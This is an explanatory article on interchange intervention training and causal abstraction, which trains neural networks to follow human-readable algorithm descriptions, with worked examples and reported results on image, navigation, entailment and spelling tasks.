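# Training neural networks to conform to human-interpretable descriptions of their algorithms

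## What it means for a network to follow a described algorithm

An ordinary program follows instructions that a person writes, while a neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Training normally specifies only what the network should output. Many internal methods can give the same outputs, so researchers who want to know which one a network uses have to work it out afterwards. In a smaller line of research, a person first describes how the network should compute, and training then pushes the network to compute that way. The description may be a program, a diagram of causes and effects, a list of concepts or a text about each part of the network.

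Researchers train networks to follow described algorithms mainly so that people can understand how the networks work and can predict and correct behaviour that tests did not cover. They also use descriptions to add human knowledge of a task when there are too few training examples.

### Layers, weights and training

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer is made of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. Most networks then apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Language models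 also contain larger components, such as attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse one of the simplest cases, a network that computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer, and W₂ holds the weights out of it. The loss is proportional to the average squared difference between ŷ and the correct answer. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The hidden activations W₁x affect the loss only through the output.

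### Same outputs, different computations

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the consequence with a network that adds three digits. On the input (x, y, z), its three hidden units have activations p = x + y, t = x + y + z and q = z. In the version that Geiger and colleagues write out, the output weights on p, t and q are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is t. This one-step network computes the whole sum at once and doesn't use the other two units. Changing the output weights to 1, 0 and 1 gives a two-step network, which first adds x and y and then adds z. Both networks give the same output on every input, such as 6 on (1, 2, 3).

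Many more networks lie between them, since output weights of 1 − b, b and 1 − b give the correct sum for any number b. All of these networks have zero loss and therefore zero gradient, so training on examples of addition does not favor one over another.

The same freedom exists in larger networks. In the network ŷ = W₂W₁x, multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse can change the hidden activations but leaves the output the same. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve a classification task perfectly while the hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. Requiring good performance on new data or resistance to input noise did not remove this freedom, but requiring resistance to noise in the weights restricted it. Some training conditions therefore favour particular internal solutions even when the task does not.

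Testing outputs more thoroughly does not always help show how a network computes. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another, and a second network in which signals only travel forward. The two networks have the same relation between input and output at the delay at which they respond. They prove that experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

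More often, two methods give the same outputs on the available inputs but different outputs on others. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the experimenters edited one digit in a picture, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels do. This hidden difference in method matters in practice because it determines how the classifiers label kinds of pictures missing from the original collection.

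### High-level models and interventions

Researchers write the description as a causal model to state exactly what the two-step network does that the one-step network does not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a rule that sets each variable from others. A description in this form is called a high-level model. For the addition task, the high-level model could be S = x + y, w = z, output = S + w.

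An alignment pairs each variable of the high-level model with a part of the network. (This sense of the word is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.) In the example, the alignment pairs S with unit p and w with unit q. Unit t is an unaligned component because no variable corresponds to it, and in the one-step network t alone produces the output.

A variable in the algorithm can also be paired with a group of units. In *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger hand-builds a network that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Four of the eight units in its first hidden layer align with the variable "the first two objects match", and the other four align with the same variable for the second pair. A variable may also lie along a direction that runs across many units. Researchers then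 search for it with an alignment map, a function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The choice of map needs limits because a sufficiently unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) recall in *Parasite Features*.

The experimenter can test an alignment with an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source, records the activation of one part, and then runs the network on the base while holding that part at the recorded value. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). On the source, S is 9, so the high-level model with S held at 9 outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The two-step network with p held at 9 also outputs 12. The one-step network, which matches the two-step network on every addition problem without the intervention, still outputs 6 because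 its output weight on p is zero. Other papers call this operation activation patching or resampling ablation.

Ablation is a broader and often cruder test. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and observes whether the output changes. Setting p to zero lowers the two-step network's answer from 6 to 3 and leaves the one-step network's answer at 6. Ablation shows whether the output depends on the component, but not what the component carries. Suppose a different network had one hidden unit holding x and another holding y + z. Zeroing the unit that holds x would change the answer from 6 to 5, so the output depends on it. An interchange intervention on that unit would give 4 + 5 = 9, where the high-level model requires 12, and so would refute the hypothesis that the unit holds x + y. A null result from ablation also needs care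 because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a redundant copy elsewhere may have preserved the erased information.

Interchange interventions also reveal differences between networks that were trained rather than built by hand. A study by He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting conditions. For each run, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose activations, when swapped in from another prompt, made the model give that prompt's answer at least 90% of the time. One head was enough in one run, while the smallest set found in another had five. These two models were 99% and 97% accurate on the task.

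Whether two networks follow "the same algorithm" depends on the level of detail. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2, can learn qualitatively different algorithms, and that changing a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly from one to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both Clock and Pizza networks fit a single, more abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. A claim that a network follows an algorithm therefore needs to state which variables the network must compute, and it leaves open how the network computes them.

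### Causal abstraction

A high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the condition for one intermediate variable V. In slightly simplified notation it is:

**H(b; V ← s) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← s) ) for all inputs b and s**

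The left side is the output of the high-level model H on the base b, with V held at the value it takes on the source s. On the right, the network N runs on b with Π(V), the part that the alignment pairs with V, held at the value it takes on s. The function κ translates the network's raw output into the terms of the high-level model, for instance by picking the class with the highest probability. When b and s are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so the condition includes ordinary agreement on outputs as a special case.

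Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source, which a computer can check exhaustively. Larger tasks have far too many pairs to check, so researchers test a sample and report the share on which the network matches the algorithm, called the interchange intervention accuracy. In Geiger's tutorial, the hand-built network matched its algorithm on all 2,048 sampled cases, including cases that swapped both variables at once.

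Geiger and colleagues treat a high-level model that meets the condition as a faithful interpretation, meaning that it agrees with how the network actually computes, whether or not it sounds plausible. Sutter and colleagues argue that matching under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a flexible alignment map can join parts of a network that are unrelated in normal operation. This is a minor concern for the addition network, where the units were fixed in advance and every pair was checked, but it grows with the freedom the experimenter has in choosing where to look.

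### Why finding the information is not enough

An easier way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the network's activations. The probe is often a linear classifier, and training it leaves the network unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property.

The one-step network shows why this falls short. Its unit p equals x + y, so a probe that copies the activation recovers the partial sum exactly, but the network then multiplies p by zero. Sutter and colleagues describe a similar case in which a working language model is given one extra neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights. The enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input, yet probing the new neuron would indicate that it represents gender.

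Better probing technique does not remove the problem. Barez and colleagues review a common safeguard, which is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy, to catch probes powerful enough to learn the labels on their own. A probe that only copies a number is too simple to be caught this way, but it still gives the wrong impression of the one-step network. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that interventions can then test.

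### Explaining a finished network and training a new one

The tools so far apply to networks that have already been trained. In the procedure Geiger and colleagues set out in 2021, a researcher proposes a high-level model, searches for an alignment between it and the network, and checks that alignment with interchange interventions. The weights never change, so if the check fails, the researcher has to revise the hypothesis. A successful check can also be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerated every candidate explanation for networks small enough to allow it, and found that several algorithms could match the same network.

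Training toward a description holds the high-level model and the alignment fixed and changes the weights. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher supplies the structure both when explaining a network and when training one, but tests it in the first case and imposes it in the second. Suppose the one-step network outputs 6 where the high-level model gives 12. A researcher explaining the network treats this as evidence against the hypothesis, while a researcher training it treats the gap of 6 as an error and reduces it by raising the output weight on p. If the hidden units stay as they are, only the output weights 1, 0 and 1 both eliminate this error and meet the ordinary requirement of correct sums. Interchange intervention training (IIT) turns this kind of error into a loss. This gives the researcher more control but weaker evidence, since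 a test that has served as the training target is no longer an independent check.

How training proceeds depends on what the person is able to write down.

| Form of description | Example for adding three digits | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete algorithm | S = x + y, then output = S + z | Match the algorithm under interchange interventions, or start from weights that already implement it |
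| Some intermediate values | The hidden layer should contain x + y | Add a loss on those values, or force the computation through them |
| A text for each component | "This unit adds the first two digits" | Rebuild the network from the texts and train for agreement with the rebuilt version |
| Only that some simple description exists | A small decision tree should be able to imitate the network | Add a penalty for complexity |

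A complete algorithm can omit much of what a network must compute. In one image task that Geiger and colleagues used in 2022, the digit in the top left corner of a grid determines which of three other handwritten digits is the answer. Their high-level model specifies this selection but assumes the digits have already been recognized.

Requiring only intermediate values is easier, because a person has to supply labels for those values but not a rule for combining them. But the one-step network already meets this requirement, since its hidden layer contains x + y, and it does not use that value to produce its output. Supervising intermediate values therefore has the same weakness as probing for them, unless something makes the output depend on those values. Concept bottleneck models, which Barez and colleagues discuss, create this dependence by passing the computation through a layer of predefined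 human concepts. Traditional versions need a complete set of concepts and lose accuracy when the set omits something relevant.

Text descriptions suit components whose role is hard to put into a formula. They are less exact than formulas, and a person or a program must translate "responds to words of praise" into a predicted activation before training can use it. Part of the interest in text descriptions comes from AI safety, because a network that works as described would be easier to check for unwanted behaviour.

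People have to specify the least when they require only that the network be simple. Barez and colleagues contrast predefined concepts with structural constraints such as sparsity, which keeps most weights or activations at zero and lets training find features that nobody listed beforehand. This helps when the right concepts are unknown. Someone must still find the description after training, much as with any finished network, although such a network should be easier to read.

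## Interchange intervention training, step by step

Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) in 2022. It performs interchange interventions during training and corrects the network whenever its answer differs from the high-level model's.

### The training procedure

The researcher first chooses a high-level model and an alignment. In the image task from Geiger and colleagues, each image is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right position, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The high-level model has one variable for the digit in each position and a rule that picks the answer. The alignment pairs each variable with the matching quarter of an early layer in the network.

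Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw two inputs, a base and a source, and pick a variable V.
2. Run the high-level model on the source and record V. Run it on the base with V held at the recorded value. Its output is the label.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the part that the alignment pairs with V. Run the network on the base with those activations in place.
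4. Use a loss to compare the network's output with the label.
5. Work backwards from the loss to find its gradient for every weight (backpropagation), and update the weights.

Suppose the base grid has 2 and 5 in the top row and 8 and 1 in the bottom row. The output is normally 5, because 2 points to the top right. If the source grid has a 7 in the top left, the high-level model's 2 is replaced with 7, which points to the bottom right, so the model outputs 1. Training then pushes the network to output 1 when it processes the base grid with the source's top left activations.

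The high-level model supplies the answers for these mixed cases, so nobody has to label them by hand. The method therefore requires a high-level model that can produce those answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that the approach is limited to tasks with a full algorithmic specification, and that the researcher must commit to an algorithm before studying the network.

The specification can have gaps if data can fill them. The high-level model for the digit grid cannot recognize handwriting, so it looks up each digit's label in the dataset. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used data to label letter puzzles whose rules are hard to write down. After swapping letters between two examples, they searched the training data for an example with exactly the resulting string and used its answer as the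 label. If there was none, they sampled another swap.

The labels can also come from another neural network. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained a small language model to match a larger one when both undergo corresponding interventions. In their illustration, both models fill in the missing word in "I ate some ___" while some of their activations are replaced with activations from a different sentence. The large model predicts "pizza" and the small one predicts "salad", so training makes the small one more likely to predict "pizza". The procedure is the same, but the large model is not a description that a person can read.

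### The loss and the accuracy score

In the notation of the causal abstraction condition, H is the high-level model, N is the network, and Π(V) is the part of the network paired with V. The IIT loss for one variable is:

**IIT loss = Σ Loss( H(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) ), summed over all pairs of inputs b and s**

Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy for Loss, which is small when the network gives the label a high probability. The function κ, which turns raw output into a definite answer, does not appear because the loss is computed from the raw output. A definite answer usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so it would provide no gradient for training.

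Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does use κ, since it counts matching answers. For a task with n possible inputs:

**IIA = (number of pairs b, s for which H(b; V ← s) = κ( N(b; Π(V) ← s) )) / n²**

If the high-level model has several intermediate variables, the researcher computes one such loss for each and adds the losses together. The loss for a variable V uses a simplified high-level model in which V is the only intermediate variable.

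Training also keeps the ordinary task loss, which compares the network's output on each unmodified input with the correct answer. The IIT loss already includes this comparison for pairs whose base and source are the same input, but such pairs are rare in a random sample. With 1,000 possible inputs, only one pair in 1,000 has the same input twice.

Geiger and colleagues therefore add the two losses, each with a weight of 1, and Huang and colleagues do the same. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) also gives both a weight of 1, and describes the ordinary loss as a guard against overfitting to the interventions.

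The additional runs slow training. Huang and colleagues report that IIT took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training of the same model. It added no weights, and the finished model needs the same compute to run as one trained the ordinary way.

### A worked example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate IIT with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes logical AND. The inputs p and q are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and the answer should be true only when both are 1. The high-level model copies the inputs into two variables, V₁ = p and V₂ = q, and outputs V₁ AND V₂. The network has two hidden units and no nonlinear function:

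**h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q**

**h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q**

**output = h₁ + h₂ − 1**

An output above 0 counts as true. The alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

The network is right on all four inputs. Its output is −1 on (0,0), −0.5 on (1,0), −0.45 on (0,1) and 0.05 on (1,1). Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 interventions on the two variables. The network gives the wrong answer on six of them, which makes its IIA 26/32, or 81.25%. In all six, the high-level model outputs true and the network outputs false:

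| Variable swapped | Base | Source | h₁ + h₂ | Output before training | Output after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (0,1) | (1,0) | 0.45 + 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| V₁ | (0,1) | (1,1) | 0.50 + 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₁ | (1,1) | (1,0) | 0.45 + 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₂ | (1,0) | (0,1) | 0.45 + 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| V₂ | (1,0) | (1,1) | 0.45 + 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| V₂ | (1,1) | (0,1) | 0.50 + 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |

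The errors arise because each hidden unit also receives a little of the other unit's input. On (1,1), h₁ gets an extra 0.05 from q and h₂ gets an extra 0.05 from p. The output is only 0.05 above the threshold, so the network needs both extras to answer correctly. An intervention that removes one lowers the output to 0, and removing both lowers it to −0.05.

Geiger and colleagues then make a single training update using the intervention in the table's top row. With h₁ taken from the source (1,0) and h₂ from the base (0,1), the output is −0.05 and the label is true. The weights they publish after the update fit a logistic loss with a step size of 0.1. This loss converts an output O into a probability of true, 1/(1 + e^(−O)), which is 0.4875 here. The shortfall from 1 is 0.5125, and multiplying it by the step size gives 0.05125. Each weight then moves by 0.05125 times the rate at which the output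 rises with that weight:

- **The constant term** has a rate of 1, so it rises from −1 to −0.9488.
- **The output weights** have rates equal to the activations they multiply, 0.45 and 0.5, so they rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256.
- **The weight from p to h₁** rises from 0.45 to 0.5012, because p is 1 in the source.
- **The weight from q to h₂** rises from 0.5 to 0.5512, because q is 1 in the base.
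- **The two weights of 0.05** multiply inputs that are 0 in this intervention, so they stay the same.

The updated network passes all 32 interventions. The six that failed earlier now have outputs of at least 0.13. The other two interventions that should give true, which use (1,1) as both base and source, have outputs of 0.23. The remaining 24 should give false, and the highest output among them is −0.28. The network still gives the correct output for all four ordinary inputs.

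Because every intervention uses the same weights, the update fixed the five failures it did not train on. It did not separate the two inputs completely, since the weights of 0.05 remain and h₁ still changes slightly with q. That change is now too small to affect any answer.

The intervention used for the update puts the network in a state with h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which none of the four inputs can produce. Augmenting the training data by swapping parts of the inputs instead would only produce the same four inputs again, and the network already answers those correctly.

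### Why some weights receive two updates

An interchange intervention joins a run on the source with a run on the base. During backpropagation, the gradient passes from the output through the later layers as usual. It then continues back into the source run through the swapped activations and into the base run through the unchanged ones.

Both runs use the same weights, so a weight in an earlier layer can affect the output through both. Its update is then the sum of one contribution from the source run and one from the base run. In the digit task, the early layers use the same weights to process the source's top left digit and the base's other three digits, so the intervention trains those weights on both grids.

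The AND network is too small for this to happen, because the weights into h₁ affect the output only through the source run and those into h₂ only through the base run. Suppose the network had one more weight, a = 1, which multiplied both inputs before they reached the hidden units. In the intervention above, the output would be 0.45a + 0.5a − 1, where the first term comes from the source run and the second from the base run. The update would therefore raise a by 0.0231 through the source run and by 0.0256 through the base run, or 0.0487 in total.

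To update weights through the source run, the software must carry gradients back through the swapped activations to the weights that produced them. If it treated the activations as fixed numbers, the weight from p to h₁ would have stayed at 0.45. The *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) saves activations from one run and uses them to replace activations in another. A user turns an ordinary intervention into IIT by enabling gradients on the model's own weights.

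### What a loss of zero guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof assumes a loss that is never negative and is zero only when the network's output translates into the label. The IIT loss is a sum of such terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The network's answer must then match the high-level model's for every base and source, which is the definition of causal abstraction for that variable.

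The converse is false, as the AND network shows. After the update, its IIA is 100%, so the high-level model is a causal abstraction of it. But its logistic loss over the 32 interventions still totals about 16. Logistic loss is positive for any finite output because the probability of the right answer is always below 1.

Training can achieve causal abstraction without reducing the loss to zero. Each wrong answer adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to this loss, so a total below that over all pairs would rule out any failure.

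Training can rarely cover all pairs, however. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, Geiger and colleagues had 500,000 training examples, which make 250 billion ordered pairs, and they trained on one million of those. Zero loss on a sample of pairs proves agreement only for the pairs in it.

How much a network can learn from training also depends on which interventions are sampled. Many interventions should leave the answer unchanged, and a network can pass those even if its output does not depend on the swapped activations. Only eight of the 32 interventions on the AND network should change the answer, and these test most directly whether the network uses the variables. Before the update, its IIA was 81.25% over all 32 interventions but only 50% on these eight.

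For the sentence task, Geiger and colleagues drew 20 sources for each base and aimed for about half to change the answer. In another task, where the network follows written commands in a grid world, they found that how they formed pairs affected performance, but left the reasons to future research. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes the dependence explicit by defining IIA relative to a chosen probability distribution over interventions.

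The 2022 loss also tests one variable at a time, whereas the later theory allows several variables to take values from different sources at once. This makes no difference for the AND network, because replacing both hidden units produces the same 16 combinations of h₁ and h₂. Suppose, however, that a network had an extra unit that stored the original input and forced the answer to false whenever both swapped values differed from it. The network would pass every test that replaces one variable, but it would wrongly answer false if the base were (0,0) and both variables came from (1,1).

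The guarantee also holds only for the alignment the researcher chose. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes another AND network that answers every ordinary input correctly but has its hidden values rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of p and q. If the base is (0,1) and h₁ comes from (1,1), the network outputs −0.26, although the high-level model gives true. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees separates p from q, and the network then passes every intervention on the rotated coordinates.

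A researcher who used the unit-by-unit alignment to explain this network would wrongly conclude that the network does not follow the algorithm. IIT can instead train the chosen units to carry the variables, but this would needlessly rearrange a network that already represents p and q separately. An alternative is to freeze the weights and train the alignment map with the same loss. Geiger, Wu and colleagues do this in distributed alignment search, which learns a suitable rotation.

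The alignment also affects whether training works. On the digit grids, Geiger and colleagues had to pair each variable with the quarter of the layer directly above its digit, probably because that kind of network keeps information from nearby pixels together. Layers close to the output did not work well. In the grid world, the choice of alignment substantially changed how well the network performed on new cases. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) warns that different alignments can yield different results. Researchers therefore have to try several alignments, even when they are confident the high-level model is right.

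### Swapping between variables of the same kind

The procedure so far always moves a value into the same variable it came from. For example, the top left digit of the source replaces the top left digit of the base. A network could pass all such tests while representing a 7 differently in each corner of the grid.

Typed IIT also swaps values between different variables of the same type. The four digit variables all take values from 0 to 9, and the four quarters of the layer are the same size, so the activations for any digit fit into any quarter. For example, a training step can copy the activations for the source's top left digit into the quarter for the base's bottom right digit. The label is the high-level model's output after the same swap. Each of the four positions can be copied into any of the four, which gives 16 kinds of swap instead of four.

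A small change to the updated AND network shows what typed swaps add. If we reverse the signs of both weights into h₂ and of its output weight, the reversals cancel, so the network still passes all 32 original interventions. But h₂ now represents true with a negative number, while h₁ uses a positive one. If we then use (1,0) as both base and source and copy h₁ from the source into h₂, the high-level model gives true, because both variables now hold true. The network outputs −0.95, which counts as false. Typed IIT would treat this as an error and push the two units toward a shared code. Without the reversed signs, the updated network already passes all 32 swaps between its two units.

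Huang and colleagues use typed IIT to teach a language model about spelling. Language models usually process text in chunks of several letters, so they don't get the individual letters as input. One task is to reverse a string. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", a swap can replace the base's third letter with the source's first letter. The high-level model then has the letters a, b and d, and outputs "dba".

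The network's activations for each chunk are a list of 512 numbers. Huang and colleagues assign 16 of them to each letter, for up to 16 letters, and leave the other 256 for information that is not about individual letters. The swap copies the 16 numbers for "d" over the 16 numbers for "c", and training pushes the output toward "dba". If they had only swapped letters in matching positions, the network could have learned a separate code for "d" in each position. Typed swaps push it toward one code that works anywhere in a word. This let Huang and colleagues average each letter's code over many training examples and use the averages to spell out chunks the model had not seen during training.

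## What interchange intervention training achieved

Geiger and colleagues first tested IIT on three tasks: picking a digit from an image, following commands in a grid world, and judging how two sentences relate. The test examples included combinations that never occurred in training, so a network that had only memorized cases would fail on them.

A network trained with IIT has an advantage over an ordinary one, because the high-level model provides extra information about the task. Geiger and colleagues therefore also tried two other ways of using that model. Multi-task training adds small classifiers that predict each of the model's variables from the part of the network paired with it, and trains the network to make those predictions accurate. Data augmentation swaps parts of the inputs instead of activations, and uses the high-level model to label the new examples.

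### Digits that point to other digits

For the digit grids, Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The training grids never had 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. The alignment paired each digit with a quarter of an early layer. Except in the last row of the table, IIT included typed swaps, which copy activations between different positions.

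| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | IIA on test grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09 | 16.88 |

Ordinary training never required the network to answer 2 when the 2 was in the top right. Multi-task training labelled every digit but used the same grids, so it didn't require this either. Nor did IIT without typed swaps, because it only replaced a top right digit with another top right digit. Data augmentation and typed IIT moved digits into new positions, and only methods that did this scored above 1%.

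Most of the improvement therefore came from one piece of causal information, that a digit means the same thing in every position, which data augmentation could supply without intervening on the network's activations. Intervening on them added another 3 percentage points, and adding multi-task labels to IIT added 2 more. Geiger and colleagues give a single figure for each method on this task, so it is unclear how much these smaller differences would vary between training runs.

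A high IIA on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones. IIT without typed swaps reached 99.47% on the training grids but only 16.88% on the test grids. Even the ordinary network scored 88.80% on the training grids, probably because ResNet18 keeps the four digits largely separate.

### Commands in a grid world

In the ReaSCAN navigation task, a network receives a command and a grid of objects and must output the actions that bring an agent to the right object. The high-level model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object in the grid, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and produces the actions.

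The network had one part that processed the grid, one that read the command, and a decoder that wrote out the actions. Geiger and colleagues split the 75 activations at the command's noun into three groups of 25, for size, colour and shape. They split the decoder's 100 starting activations into two groups of 50, for the two distances.

The tests covered four kinds of new case. The "novel colour" commands referred to yellow squares, although training had included only yellow circles and squares of other colours. "Novel size" used small cylinders. "Novel direction" placed the object to the south-west of the agent, and "novel length" required 11 to 13 actions, when training had required at most 10. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence matched. Each cell below gives test accuracy first and IIA second, in percent.

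| Training method | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

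Geiger and colleagues report no data augmentation for this task, so the useful comparison is between IIT and multi-task training, which both used the values of the same variables. They did about equally well on new colours, but IIT was 26 points more accurate on new sizes. This is likely because multi-task training only requires the activations to contain the size, whereas IIT also trains the rest of the network to use it.

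IIT alone almost completely failed on new directions, even though its interventions could in principle have covered them. For example, if the base has an object to the south-east and the source has one to the north-west, swapping in the source's horizontal distance gives the high-level model an object to the south-west. The IIA of 5.24% shows that the network did not follow the high-level model on these test cases. This may be because the decoder also has direct access to the grid and the command, so it does not have to rely on the activations paired with the distances.

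Combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy on all four tests. But the combined network still failed on about 85% of new directions and 74% of longer sequences, so adding the right description did not ensure that the network applied it everywhere.

### Relations between sentences

In the language task, MQNLI, a model must decide whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Geiger and colleagues used BERT, a 12-layer language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. In earlier work, BERT had reached about 90% accuracy after training on this task.

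The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. In the example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The high-level model combines this relation with the rest of the two sentences to get the answer. The experimenters aligned the variable with the activations at the first sentence's verb and tried six layers.

IIT reached nearly 100% on both test accuracy and IIA when the experimenters placed the variable at layer 6 or later. With the same description and training method, accuracy was lower when they placed it in the first few layers. The network must bring in information from the second sentence to represent the relation at the first sentence's verb, and the early layers give it little opportunity to do that.

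Data augmentation also gave perfect test accuracy, but its IIA was very low. The network could answer every question without storing the phrase relation at the chosen verb. It might have stored the relation somewhere else or used another method. In the digit task, data augmentation had raised both scores, probably because ResNet18 already kept the digits separate. BERT has no such built-in separation, so here it took interventions on the activations to make the network store the relation in a known place.

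### Compressing language models

Wu and colleagues used IIT to train small language models with 3 or 6 layers to match the 12-layer BERT. The baseline was standard distillation, which trains the small network to match the large one's outputs and final activations on ordinary text, without interventions.

For the 6-layer network, the best version with IIT lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts missing words, from 15.69 to 13.45. The average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, rose from 75.80 to 77.14. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 70.23% to 71.96%. The paper's reported gains of 1.77% on GLUE and 2.46% on SQuAD are relative to the starting scores, and amount to 1.34 and 1.73 points. The figures are averages over 15 runs, and the GLUE gain is about three times the typical variation between runs.

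Wu and colleagues also point out that their small network reached 97% of the GLUE score of a published 6-layer model with 97% less training data. But standard distillation on the same reduced data reached 95%, so IIT accounts for only a small part of this efficiency.

The alignment mattered here too. Pairing every layer of the small network with layers of the large one gave a perplexity of 13.59, compared with 14.32 for pairing only a middle layer and 14.93 for pairing two layers with late ones. These results show that interventions can be a useful training signal even when no one has written a description of the algorithm.

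### Spelling inside a language model

Huang and colleagues trained T5-small, a small language model that processes words in chunks, on their spelling tasks with and without typed IIT. They compared both versions with ByT5, which reads and writes individual characters. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. "New chunks" are chunks the model had not seen during training on the task.

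| Task | T5-small | T5-small with IIT | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string, new chunks | 0.25 | 28.01 | 99.09 |
| Convert units, new chunks | 65.00 | 67.65 | 84.39 |
| Unscramble a word, new chunks | 2.91 | 72.63 | 74.71 |
| Correct a single word, new chunks | 63.21 | 63.91 | 80.08 |
| Correct a word using its context | 36.59 | 46.55 | 33.66 |
| Find a hidden word, new chunks | 24.07 | 61.27 | 68.62 |
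| Find a hidden word, overlapping words and reworded clue | 64.13 | 64.82 | 57.52 |

IIT helped most when the model had to spell out new chunks, but the gains ranged from 0.7 to 70 points. Part of the improvement comes from an extra step that spells out these chunks using averaged letter codes. That step depends on each letter having a consistent code in a known place, so the improvement is still evidence that the imposed structure is useful. When Huang and colleagues plotted the codes, those for the same letter in different positions clustered together, which did not happen in the ordinary model.

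ByT5 remained far better at reversing strings, which needs no knowledge of meaning. The IIT model did better when it had to combine spelling with context, such as deciding whether "actuall" should be "actual" or "actually". IIT with a description of how words are made of letters helped the small model, but not enough to match GPT-3, a much larger model that got 78.40% on that task without IIT.

### Predicting blood glucose

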